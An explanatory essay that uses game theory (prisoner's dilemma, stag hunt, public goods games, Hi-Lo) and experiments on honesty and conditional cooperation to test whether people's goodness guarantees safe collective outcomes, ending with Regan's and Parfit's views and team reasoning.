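# Does the goodness of most people make collective outcomes safe?

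## The question and the games used to study it

A collective outcome is a result that many people's choices produce together and that no one person chooses alone. Examples include the number of fish left in a sea and a war that neither side wanted. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have long asked how such outcomes depend on the character of the people involved. One common, hopeful answer is that collective outcomes will be safe because most people mean well.

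People rely on this inference more often than they spell it out. Sam Altman came close to spelling it out when he explained the thinking behind OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded. In remarks that Elektor, an electronics magazine, reported, Altman said that humans are protected against a Dr. Evil by the fact that "most humans are good" and can together contain the bad ones. He expected a large number of AI systems to keep the occasional bad actor in check in the same way. As an argument, the inference looks like this:

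- Premise 1: Most people are good.
- Premise 2: If each person acts well given what they know, the group does well.
- Premise 3: The few who act badly cannot spoil the result.
- Conclusion: Collective outcomes are safe.

Premise 1 is about people's character. Premise 2 concerns only the collective outcome when everyone in a group acts well. The argument also needs Premise 3 because Premise 1 covers only most people. Whether Premise 3 is true depends on how individual acts combine. A few bad acts matter less when the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's acts than when it depends on the single worst act.

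The premises might support the conclusion in two senses. On the guarantee reading, the goodness of most people makes safety certain. A single coherent case, even an invented one, of well-meaning people producing a catastrophe refutes this. On the evidence reading, goodness only makes safety more likely, and no single case can refute it. Testing it requires estimating how often the joint efforts of good people go wrong, and how much more often they would go wrong if the people were worse. Altman's words were "far more likely", and most people who rely on the inference would probably fall back on a similar claim if pressed. But a worthwhile reduction in risk may not make anyone safe, for example if goodness cuts the chance of disaster from one in two to one in three.

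Here, an outcome is "safe" if the probability of catastrophe stays low over the period considered, whatever the average result. Suppose that each year a society has a 99 percent chance of gaining 10 units of wealth and a 1 percent chance of losing 100. On average it gains almost 9 units a year. But if it cannot recover from the loss, it has about a 63 percent chance of suffering that catastrophe within a century. Conversely, a town that never agrees to repair its roads does worse than it could, year after year, but is not in any particular danger.

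### Three games

Much of the work on Premise 2 uses game theory. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Payoffs represent how a player ranks the outcomes, based on whatever that player cares about. The mathematics doesn't require players to be selfish, though textbook examples can make them seem so because the payoffs tend to be money or years in prison. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can better achieve their own aims by changing only their own choice, even if nobody likes the outcome.

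The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing, whatever the other does. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. In the table, higher numbers are better and your payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
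| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. You do better by defecting either way, and the other player can reason the same way. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

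Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on the game at the Rand Corporation, where they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they seem to have seen it as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Their colleagues did not settle into unconditional defection. According to the same entry, the dilemma does not depend on selfish payoffs, which matters a good deal for Premise 2. People who rationally pursue any goals that conflict in the right pattern may each achieve less than if they had acted otherwise.

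In an assurance game, the difficulty is trust. Skyrms takes an example from Rousseau in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004). Two hunters can each go after a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other hunts, so there are two Nash equilibria, and both hunters are better off in the one where they hunt stag. Neither gains by letting the other down. Yet a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects a payoff of 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, and so hunts hare. Hunting stag is worth the risk only to a hunter who thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. Skyrms reports experiments in which subjects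 played games of this kind repeatedly with changing partners. Stag hunting was the most frequent choice in the first round, and groups then drifted to all stag or all hare, depending on how many members had started with each.

Trust is harder to sustain in larger groups. If a thousand hunters must all turn up, with the same payoffs and each deciding independently, the stag is worth the risk only if each hunter believes that every one of the other 999 is about 99.97 percent likely to come. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century with the example of a meadow that two neighbours can agree to drain but a thousand cannot. Skyrms reads the passage as an assurance game, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* reads it as a case of free riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving the work to others. Hume's text supports both readings, since he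 mentions both the difficulty of coordinating a complicated plan and each neighbour's wish to shift the burden onto the rest. Kinder neighbours would be less inclined to shift the burden, but they might find the plan just as hard to coordinate.

Repetition can also turn one game into another. Skyrms calculates the expected totals for the prisoner's dilemma above when there is a 60 percent chance of another round after each one. Each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Two conditional players get 5 each, while someone who always defects against a conditional player gets 4.5, so cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation. Two constant defectors get 2.5 each, while a conditional player who meets one gets 1.5, so defection is still the best reply to defection. The chance of meeting again has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an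 assurance game, in which cooperation is possible but not certain.

For larger groups, experimenters mostly use the public goods game. A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as street lighting or clean air. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran in the laboratory, four players each receive 20 tokens. They decide simultaneously how many to keep and how many to put into a common project, and every token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four. A player who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns

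20 − *g* + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added together).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6 whatever the others do. The four players together receive 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games (2025)* calls the 0.4 by its usual name, the marginal per capita return, which is the factor that multiplies contributions (here 1.6) divided by the number of players. If everyone gives either all 20 tokens or none, the earnings are as follows.

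| Players who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

In every row, a contributor would earn 12 more by keeping the tokens. By the tenth and last round, between 53 and 75 percent of Fehr and Gächter's players were giving nothing, and the others gave little.

That decline does not always happen. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports on a ten-round game played by groups of five in 134 Honduran villages, where each player could contribute up to 12 lempiras a round. As in the laboratory, contributing cost a player more than it returned to that player. Some groups still settled into lasting high cooperation, and others into lasting low cooperation. If every villager had cared only about their own lempiras and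 reasoned as the theory assumes, all the groups should have ended up with low cooperation.

A group whose members each earn 20 when they could have earned 32 is poorer, but not necessarily unsafe. The game is relevant to safety when the public good is itself a form of protection. If the tokens pay for a flood barrier, low contributions raise the chance of drowning.

### Self-interest as the diagnosis

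Two works of the 1960s made collective failure a standard topic in the social sciences, and both derived it from self-interest. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not contribute to a common interest unless somebody coerces them or offers a separate reward for taking part. Each member gives up everything they contribute but gets only a small share of the resulting benefit, and they benefit from the others' contributions anyway. Olson was disputing a view he found throughout economics and political science, that people with a common interest will act together to further it. He treated small groups as a partial exception, though he expected even their contributions to fall short of the best level in most cases.

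Olson's main example was the labour union. Higher wages are a public good for the workers in a trade, but a striker goes without wages until the employer settles, while a worker who crosses the picket line keeps earning. Olson thought this explained why large unions had nearly always depended on compulsory membership and why strikes had so often turned violent.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, which Hardin puts at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in overgrazing damage, because all the herdsmen share it. So he keeps adding animals, as does everyone else, until the pasture is gone. Hardin's figures don't quite produce a tragedy, because a total damage of 1 only cancels a gain of 1. The damage must exceed the gain, as it does on a pasture already at its limit.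 Suppose there are ten herdsmen and each extra animal does 2 units of damage, spread evenly. A herdsman who adds an animal gains 1 and bears only 0.2 of the damage from it, but if all ten add one, each bears 2 in total and ends up worse off by 1.

If self-interest causes free rider problems, goodness looks like a solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among three. The first is to change what people are able to do, for instance by fencing the pasture. The second is to change the consequences of their choices by imposing penalties, which was Thomas Hobbes's solution. The third is to change what people want, which the entry calls the Socratic solution, after Socrates' claim that injustice is never in a person's true interest. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a player who valued the other three players' money as much as their own would contribute all 20 tokens, because each token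 is worth 1 if kept and 1.6 to the group if contributed. A herdsman who felt the whole damage as his own would weigh a loss of 2 against a gain of 1 and keep the animal off the pasture.

Neither Olson nor Hardin believed in this cure, but they doubted different premises. Olson doubted Premise 2. He thought that even a wholly unselfish member of a large group would hold back, since no one would notice the difference one contribution made. Hardin was readier to grant Premise 2. In a later essay for Econlib, an online library of economics, he allowed that a commons might work if everyone were unselfish and thought ahead. But he denied Premise 3, writing that "a single nonangel in the commons spoils the environment for all." In his account, the nonangel first profits at the angels' expense, and then some of the angels, seeing that they are losing out, stop being angels.

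Most of the loss comes in the second stage, if the others stop giving in response to the free rider. In the public goods game above, one free rider alongside three full contributors lowers each contributor's payoff from 32 to 24, which is still more than the 20 they would get if nobody gave. Hardin offered the Hutterites, devout farming communities in the northwestern United States, as evidence that even earnest people stop contributing under some conditions. He wrote that shame keeps members contributing in colonies of fewer than about 150 people but loses its force above that size. The case is suggestive, but it concerns group size at least as much as the presence of a bad member.

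Hardin rejected appeals to conscience in his 1968 article, although he called for "a fundamental extension in morality" in its abstract. He argued that people who respond to a plea to have fewer children will leave fewer descendants than people who ignore it, so if parents pass on their attitudes, by genes or by upbringing, conscience will gradually die out. He claimed that this argument applies to any commons, but that seems hasty, since a herdsman who keeps fewer animals does not obviously have fewer children. Like Bernard Mandeville, Adam Smith and Immanuel Kant, Hardin wanted a social order that did not depend on virtue, but he did not trust Smith's invisible hand to supply it. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", with taxes and parking fines as examples.

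Coercion works in the laboratory, but it still depends on people's motives. Fehr and Gächter also ran their game with an extra stage, in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. When the same four people stayed together, 82.5 percent of players contributed all 20 tokens in the final round. Players who cared only about money would not have paid to punish anyone in that round, because they had no later round in which to recover the cost. The threat that made selfish players contribute came from people who were angry enough at free riders to punish them at a loss.

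## What it means to say that most people are good

The players who paid to punish free riders in the last round may have been more angry than kind, yet the threat they posed kept contributions high. Whether they were good people depends on what "good" means. In Premise 1 it could mean at least four things:

- Caring about others' welfare: giving something up so that other people are better off.
- Honesty: not deceiving people or taking what is theirs.
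- Unwillingness to harm: refusing to injure others, even for gain.
- Conditional cooperation: doing your share of a joint effort if you expect others to do theirs.

A person can have any of these qualities without the others. An accountant who would never falsify a figure may give nothing to charity. Someone who would never hit a stranger may leave all the cleaning to their flatmates. A conditional cooperator may pay all their tax in a country where everyone else does, but cheat if they live where tax evasion is universal.

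The four qualities protect against different failures. Honesty stops a fishing captain from lying about the catch, but an honest captain can still overfish. Evidence that people are honest therefore does little to support an argument that depends on them caring about each other's welfare.

### Lost wallets

Much of the best evidence on honesty comes from an experiment with lost wallets. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports on 17,303 wallets that research assistants handed in across 355 cities in 40 countries. The assistant gave the wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or police station, said they had found it around the corner, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent card case that held a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent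 of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. In 38 of the 40 countries, the rate was higher for wallets with money. The researchers also tried a larger sum in the United States, Britain and Poland, where the rate rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with $13.45 and 72 percent with $94.15.

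The key was useful only to the owner, so it helped to separate concern for the owner from honesty. When the researchers left the key out of wallets with money, the reporting rate fell by 9.2 percentage points, so some people cared about the owner's loss. But concern for the owner probably does not explain why larger sums made people more honest, since the temptation to keep the money grew as well. In a separate survey, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, while the key made no reliable difference. Cohn and colleagues concluded that many people return money because they do not want to see themselves as thieves. Someone who returns a stranger's $94 for that reason may not be inclined to give a stranger $94 of their own.

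The overall email rate of 51 percent is barely a majority, and country averages ranged from 14 to 76 percent. But an employee who doesn't send an email has not necessarily stolen anything. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in 2023 and also counted how many wallets they could recover. According to FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, their email rate was much the same as the original study's, but they found considerably more honesty when they judged it by the number of wallets recovered. Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, three of the original authors, have questioned whether keeping a wallet safe is a better sign of honesty than emailing the owner.

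Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty...*, replaced the email address with a code that opened WeChat, the messaging app that most people in China use. In Shanghai and Beijing, 59.3 percent of recipients made contact about wallets without money, compared with 7 percent in China in the original experiment. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the designs differed in other ways. Still, the original rates probably understate honesty wherever people seldom use email. The experiment's design could also have inflated the rates. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost wallet found honesty* points out that the assistant had apparently just chosen not to keep the wallet, which may have encouraged the employee to be honest too.

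The experiment does not isolate unwillingness to harm. People might return a wallet because keeping it would harm its owner, but they might also do so out of honesty or kindness. Premise 1 may be easiest to believe if "good" means unwilling to harm, since few people would injure a stranger for $94. But this unwillingness is a weak safeguard, because people can do a good deal of collective damage by driving to work or failing to help, and neither feels much like injuring anyone.

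### Conditional cooperators

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured how many people will cooperate if others do. They had 44 students in Zurich play Fehr and Gächter's four-player public goods game once. Each student chose a contribution and also filled in a table stating how many of their 20 tokens they would give for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20. In each group, one randomly chosen player gave what their table specified, so students had a reason to fill it in carefully.

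A player who cared only about their own money would enter 0 in every row, and one who cared a lot about the others would enter 20 in every row. Contributing a token costs the player 0.6 and gives the other three 1.2 between them, however much they contribute. So anyone who values the others' money more than half as much as their own should give everything, even to a group of free riders. As *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes, standard theories of altruism predict a contribution that does not depend on what others give. Half of the students instead gave more when the others gave more.

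Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social preferences, beliefs and the dynamics of free riding*, found a similar mix among 140 students.

| Type of player | 44 students (2001) | 140 students (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 50% | 55% |
| Free rider, who gives nothing whatever others give | 30% | 23% |
| Gives more as others do, up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
| Other | 7% | 10% |

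If willingness to cooperate counts as goodness, about half of these students were good. But only four of the 22 conditional cooperators in the 2001 experiment gave exactly as much as the others, and most of the rest tended to give somewhat less.

That small bias may be enough to ruin cooperation. Fischbacher and Gächter also had their 140 students play ten rounds, in new groups each time, and asked them before each round how much they expected the others to give. Contributions fell in all six sessions. To find out why, the researchers simulated the game. When simulated players gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at their starting level of about 8 tokens, but when they followed the tables the real students had filled in, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory.

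The researchers then took out the differences between players, so that there were no free riders and everyone followed the same average rule:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others).

Contributions still fell at almost the same speed, although they levelled off towards the end. To see why, suppose that everyone starts by giving 8 tokens and expects the others to repeat their last contribution. In the second round everyone gives 0.956 + 0.425 × 8, or about 4.4. They give 2.8 in the third round and 2.1 in the fourth, and end up near 1.7. The real students took longer to reach that level because after each round they moved their expectations only part of the way towards what others had just given.

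The average rule includes the free riders, whose zeros pull it down. Without them, the 0.425 rises only to about 0.55, and contributions still sink to around 2.8 tokens out of 20. Hardin thought that a single nonangel could spoil a commons, but in this game contributions sink even without a free rider if everyone gives a little less than they think the others do.

If people who do less than their share are not really good, then very few of the students were good, and Premise 1 is doubtful. Even perfect matching would not guarantee a good result. People who match one another exactly will keep giving whatever they first expect others to give, whether that is 20 tokens or 2. Their wish to match turns the public goods game into something like an assurance game, in which the result depends on what they believe about each other.

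### What people believe about each other

Those beliefs can be badly wrong. Fischbacher and Gächter write that by the end of their experiment, players of every type behaved as if they cared only about money, though only a minority did. Anyone who saw just the last round would have concluded that nearly everyone was selfish.

A similar mistake may be common outside the laboratory. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk collected interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey*. They report in Evans (2024), *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*, that 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. Asked to guess how many of their compatriots would say the same, people guessed 43 percent on average, according to Our World in Data. People guessed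 too low in every country. A majority was willing to contribute in 114 countries, but in 110 most people thought only a minority was willing.

The four economists argue that this pessimism is harmful because people are conditional cooperators. Someone who would do their part alongside 69 percent of the country may hold back if they expect only 43 percent to join in. Others see this and conclude that their own pessimism was right. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024), the same economists suggest that Americans could get stuck in "an equilibrium with low climate engagement" for this reason, even if most of them privately want action.

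In one experiment, US adults divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Telling people that 62 percent of Americans try to fight global warming raised the average gift by $12, and telling them that 79 percent think people should try raised it by $16. These increases of about 5 and 6 percent suggest that beliefs about others had a small effect. People's character mattered more. With other traits held constant, respondents who were one standard deviation more altruistic gave $52 more. The same difference in positive reciprocity, the inclination to return kindness, was associated with only $8 more, so caring about others and responding to their conduct are evidently different traits.

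Later tests have been less encouraging. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many of their compatriots accept that humans are changing the climate, but telling them the true figure had almost no effect on their willingness to act. Responding to an earlier result of this kind, Falk told Anthropocene Magazine, in *You're probably underestimating the willingness of your fellow citizens to act* (2024), that telling people about others' willingness to act might work better than telling them about others' views.

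The psychologists Kevin Tiede, Katharina Maur and Cornelia Betsch published a test of that suggestion in 2026. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, reports that they surveyed more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. Participants who learned that 68 percent of people were willing to contribute became more willing themselves, but they did not donate more. This may differ from the earlier American result because participants in that study were dividing money the researchers had offered, while Tiede and his colleagues asked people for 1 percent of their own household income. The researchers in the earlier study also carried out the decisions of only 25 participants.

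The researchers also compared what people said with what they did. In one survey, 37 percent said they would donate to the conservation charity WWF, and 4 percent did so when they got the chance. On average, participants guessed that 34 percent were willing and that 23 percent had donated, so they slightly underestimated other people's willingness and greatly overestimated their donations. The researchers think people guess closer to the middle when they are unsure, as University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* explains. If so, people may underestimate a large majority without having a low opinion of human nature. The overestimate of donations also makes it harder to blame inaction on pessimism, because conditional cooperators in the laboratory respond to what they expect others to do, and these participants expected far more people to donate than did.

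### Small stakes and cheap answers

The drop from 37 percent to 4 percent supports a broader objection, that nearly all this evidence makes people look better than they are because they had little to lose. Perhaps most people are good only in such situations. Saying yes to an interviewer requires no sacrifice, the students in the public goods experiments took home an average of $21 to $30, and no wallet held more than $94.15. People who can do serious damage may have a career or a fortune at stake.

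The wallet experiment provides a partial answer. The employees did not know they were being studied, and they were more honest when the wallet held more money. But when Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public to predict the American results, their average guess fell from 73 percent for a wallet with no money to 55 percent for one with $94.15. A group of 279 academic economists also expected a fall, though a slight one. Both groups seem to have assumed that a larger temptation makes people behave worse, and to have overlooked that keeping more money also feels more like theft. People may still give in to temptation at some sum well above $94, but the experiment gives no reason to think that honesty disappears as soon as the stakes rise.

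That answer does not apply to generosity, because nobody feels like a thief for keeping their own income. The climate figures need a different defence. Tiede told Milligan that people's statements and donations are not directly comparable, and that more people might have given with more time and a choice of recipient. A conditional cooperator may also see little point in donating alone but still vote for a tax that everyone has to pay. The survey team told Evans that Americans who wanted more political action also tended to support specific measures such as a carbon tax, but cautioned against treating general support as support for any particular policy. On this reading, many of the 69 percent would join a common effort if somebody organised one, but would do little on their own.

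## When everyone wants the best outcome for all

To see whether better people would remove these doubts, suppose that Premise 1 were true in the strongest sense. Everyone is good, counts each person's welfare equally, and agrees about which outcomes are better. Premise 3 is then unnecessary because nobody acts badly, and the argument depends on Premise 2 alone.

Perfect altruists of this kind escape the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier version of the game, the players' payoffs total 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Someone who wants the highest total does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The philosopher Donald Regan proves in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) that people who share all their aims can never face a true prisoner's dilemma. If each person has an act that is best whatever the others do, people can switch to those acts one at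 a time from any combination of choices, and no switch can make the shared result worse. The final combination is therefore at least as good as the first.

A similar argument shows that the best outcome for a group of perfect altruists is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can do better by their own aims by changing only their own choice. Because they all share the same aims, a change that was better by one member's aims would lead to an outcome better than the best, which is impossible.

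They may never reach it, though, because other outcomes can be equilibria too.

### Regan's case

Regan imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other's choice. A means leaving the button alone, and B means pressing it. The table shows only one number for each result because Whiff and Poof agree on its value.

| | Poof does A | Poof does B |
|---|---|---|
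| Whiff does A | 6 | 0 |
| Whiff does B | 0 | 10 |

If Whiff and Poof both do A, the result is worth 6. If either had done B while the other still did A, the result would have been worth 0. So each has done the best possible given what the other did, but together they have failed to get the 10 that was available.

The stag hunt becomes this same game when the hunters are perfect altruists. Their combined payoffs are 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they split up. Subtracting 3 from each total and doubling the result gives 10, 6 and 0, and this rescaling doesn't change what anyone should do. Altruism makes stag easier to choose, because a selfish hunter has to think the other is more than 75 percent likely to hunt stag, while an altruistic one has to think it only more than 37.5 percent likely. But two altruists who each expect the other to hunt hare will still hunt hare.

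Game theorists call this kind of game Hi-Lo. Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, illustrate it with a burning building in which fire has trapped two children in one room and a third child in another. Two neighbours enter from different sides. Each has time to reach only one room, and a rescue will succeed only if both go to the same one. If both go to the room with one child, they save that child and lose the other two. Yet if either neighbour had gone to the other room instead, nobody would have been saved.

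The inferior equilibrium can be far worse than that. Suppose two engineers control separate floodgates above a town. If both open their gates, nobody dies. If neither does, 1,000 people drown, and if only one does, the uneven surge drowns 1,100. When both gates stay shut, neither engineer could have saved anyone by opening just their own.

### Moral harmony and adaptability

Moral harmony is the principle that if everyone does what morality requires, the group does as well as it can. *Evaluating the Uncooperativeness Solution to the Mismatch Problem* names the philosophers Baier and Castañeda as apparent supporters. Premise 2 is similar but weaker, since it requires only that the group do well.

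Regan's case shows that act utilitarianism violates moral harmony. According to act utilitarianism, each person should do whatever has the best consequences given what other people do. Whiff and Poof both satisfy it when both do A. Almeida (1994), in *Collective Rationality and Simple Utilitarian Theories*, objects that this violation is less damaging than it sounds, because it does not mean that the group would do better if its members neglected their obligations. Whiff and Poof would also have satisfied act utilitarianism if both had done B, since B is the right act when the other person does B. The problem is that there are two ways for everyone to act rightly, and one has a worse outcome.

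Regan wanted a theory that rules out the worse way. One candidate is that people should do their part in whatever pattern of behaviour would be best for everyone. If both follow it, they get 10. But if Poof does A regardless, Whiff will still do B, and they will get 0 when 6 was available. Regan therefore wanted a theory to be what he called adaptable, meaning that the people who follow it, whoever and however many they are, together produce the best result they can, given what everyone else does.

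He then proved that no traditional theory is adaptable. By a traditional theory he meant one that tells people only which acts to perform, such as pressing a button or leaving it alone. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some traditional theory is adaptable, and that Poof does A.
2. If Whiff follows the theory, Whiff must produce the best result still available, which is 6. So the theory must tell Whiff to do A. Since it is only about acts, doing A is all it takes to follow it.
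3. By the same reasoning, Poof follows the theory by doing A when Whiff does A.
4. So when both do A, both are following the theory, and they get 6 instead of 10. The theory is not adaptable after all.

Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, avoids this result by requiring certain beliefs and attitudes as well as acts. Each person must be ready to cooperate, work out who else is ready, and predict how everyone else will behave. They must then identify the best plan for the cooperators and do their part in it. If Poof is stubborn or confused, Whiff is the only cooperator, so the best plan is for Whiff to do A.

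| What you follow | Result if the other person does A regardless | Result if both follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Do what is best given what the other does | 6 | 6 or 10 |
| Do your part in the best pattern for everyone | 0 | 10 |
| Cooperative utilitarianism | 6 | 10 |

The difficult step is identifying the cooperators. Whiff and Poof each count as one only if they have correctly identified the other as one. To avoid this circularity, Regan has each person start by treating everyone as a possible cooperator. They then remove anyone who has made a mistake, work out the plan again, and repeat this until nobody left has made one. He admits that the theory cannot fully explain how they all stop checking at the same point. In practice, he expects people to take a short cut, with Whiff and Poof each deciding that the other is willing, from experience or "general trust in his fellow-man".

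So the theory relies on trust but does not create it. Suppose Whiff and Poof each wrongly take the other for a non-cooperator. Both then do A and get 6. Regan's guarantee still holds, but only because he defines following the theory in a way that excludes people who misjudge each other. Anyone could protect Premise 2 in the same way, by defining a good person as one who is never wrong about other people. But Premise 1 would then be very hard to believe, because so many people in the climate survey misjudged their compatriots.

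Other philosophers have looked for a fault in the character of people like Whiff and Poof. Michael Zimmerman argued that people should do the best they can while avoiding intransigence, which means acting the same way no matter what others do. *Evaluating the Uncooperativeness Solution to the Mismatch Problem* describes an election that fits this definition. The only two voters are both determined to elect the worse candidate, and each would vote for him even if the other did not, though a tie would be even worse than his winning. But Whiff may do A only because Poof seems likely to do A. If they choose at the same moment, Whiff would still have done A had Poof unexpectedly done B, but because of a mistaken prediction about Poof rather than a refusal to cooperate.

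The same paper describes a stranger case, in which faulty voting machines make it impossible for two voters to vote differently. Both vote for the worse candidate, though neither is uncooperative, since each would have chosen the better one if the other had. It is debatable whether either voter had a choice, but the case of the mistaken Whiff shows the same problem without faulty machines.

### Parfit's reply

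The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *What We Together Do* (1988) that Regan made the problem harder than it was. When Whiff and Poof both do A, each acts rightly, because neither could have done better alone. Yet they can truthfully say "we acted wrongly", because together they could have done better. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, since several people can each be weak and still be strong together. He proposed adding one sentence to act utilitarianism: we act rightly if we produce the best outcome we could produce. He offered this sentence as a replacement for the second half of Regan's book.

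That sentence describes the failure but doesn't help people prevent it. For practical guidance, Parfit asked what people should do given the evidence they have. Suppose that ten miners are trapped together in one of two flooding shafts, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and nobody if they are in the other. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine wherever they are. A rescuer should close the third gate, even though one of the other two would save all ten. Premise 2 is likewise about people who act well given what they know.

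Parfit thought that Whiff and Poof have an easy choice, given their evidence. Only one outcome is best, and each knows that the other wants it too. That makes it the obvious outcome to coordinate on, so each should expect the other to aim for it. Even if Whiff had no idea what Poof would do, and treated Poof as equally likely to choose A or B, B would have an expected value of 5 and A only 3.

Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, reject both arguments as accounts of what rationality requires. The fact that an outcome stands out gives Whiff a reason to aim for it only if Whiff has some reason to think that Poof will too, and Poof is in the same position. The argument from equal odds undermines itself, because if it is sound, Poof will also use it and is then certain to do B, so the odds were never equal. These objections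 are serious if the aim is to derive cooperation from rationality alone, but they matter less in practice, since Colman and Gold report that virtually everyone chooses the better option in Hi-Lo experiments.

Parfit's reply helps less when several outcomes are equally good. In his example, two rescuers who cannot communicate must each choose one of three options. They save nine people if both choose the first, ten if both choose the second or both choose the third, and nobody if their choices differ. The second and third options are equally attractive, so if each rescuer picked one of them at random, they would match only half the time and save five people on average. Parfit thinks they should both choose the first option, which stands out as the only one that can save exactly nine. They would then save nine people with near certainty, but a tenth would die because they could not communicate.

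In an example of Regan's, two people in identical positions can each do A or B, and they get the best result only if they act differently. The result is worth 4 if exactly one of them does B, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. If each thinks the other equally likely to do A or B, the expected value of doing B is 3.5 and that of doing A is 2. So both do B and get 3. They have the same aims and the same information, but no way to tell which of them should do A.

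Misleading evidence can do more damage. Parfit imagines that a credible joker has told Whiff and Poof that the other will do A. Each now has good reason to do A, and they get 6. Parfit blames the joker rather than act utilitarianism, and argues that no other theory would do better overall in problems of this kind. That may be a fair defence of act utilitarianism, but the guarantee reading of Premise 2 still fails, because both people wanted the best outcome and acted well given what they knew. If a joker had misled the two engineers in the same way, 1,000 people would have drowned. The same can happen without a joker if people are already too pessimistic about each other.

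Conversation is the obvious remedy, and perfect altruists have an advantage in using it. Gold and Colman report an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that talking may not help selfish players in a stag hunt. In his version, a hunter who goes after hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other also hunts hare. Even a hunter who has already decided on hare therefore has a motive to promise to hunt stag, so the promise is worthless as evidence. A perfect altruist who has decided on hare would rather the other hunted hare too, because their combined payoff is then 14, compared with 8 if the other hunts stag and gets nothing. The altruist will therefore want to be honest about the plan. People who know they share the same aims can take each other at their word.

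### Thinking as a team

Making the players more altruistic does not help them choose in Hi-Lo, as Gold and Colman show with a little algebra. Suppose that each player gives the other's payoff a weight of *w* and their own a weight of 1 − *w*. Both players always receive the same amount, *x*, so each values the result at

(1 − *w*)*x* + *wx* = *x*,

whatever *w* may be. A saint and an egoist face exactly the same table.

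In ordinary game theory, Whiff asks, "What should I do, given what I expect Poof to do?" In the theory of team reasoning, each player instead asks, "What should we do?", and then does their part. According to Gold's *Team Reasoning*, Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory separately, partly to explain how people solve games like Hi-Lo. The best thing for Whiff and Poof to do is for both to choose B. If both reason as a team, and each knows that the other does, neither has to guess what the other expects them to expect.

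But Whiff still needs to know whether Poof is thinking as part of the team. In Bacharach's theory, a player does so with probability ω, and team reasoners take ω into account. If Whiff is a team reasoner and Poof will do A unless Poof is one too, a plan for team reasoners to do B has an expected value of 10ω for Whiff, while a plan for them to do A gives a certain 6. The plan to do B is better only if ω is above 0.6. If Whiff thinks there is an even chance that Poof is a team reasoner, the best plan for the team is to do A, the inferior equilibrium.

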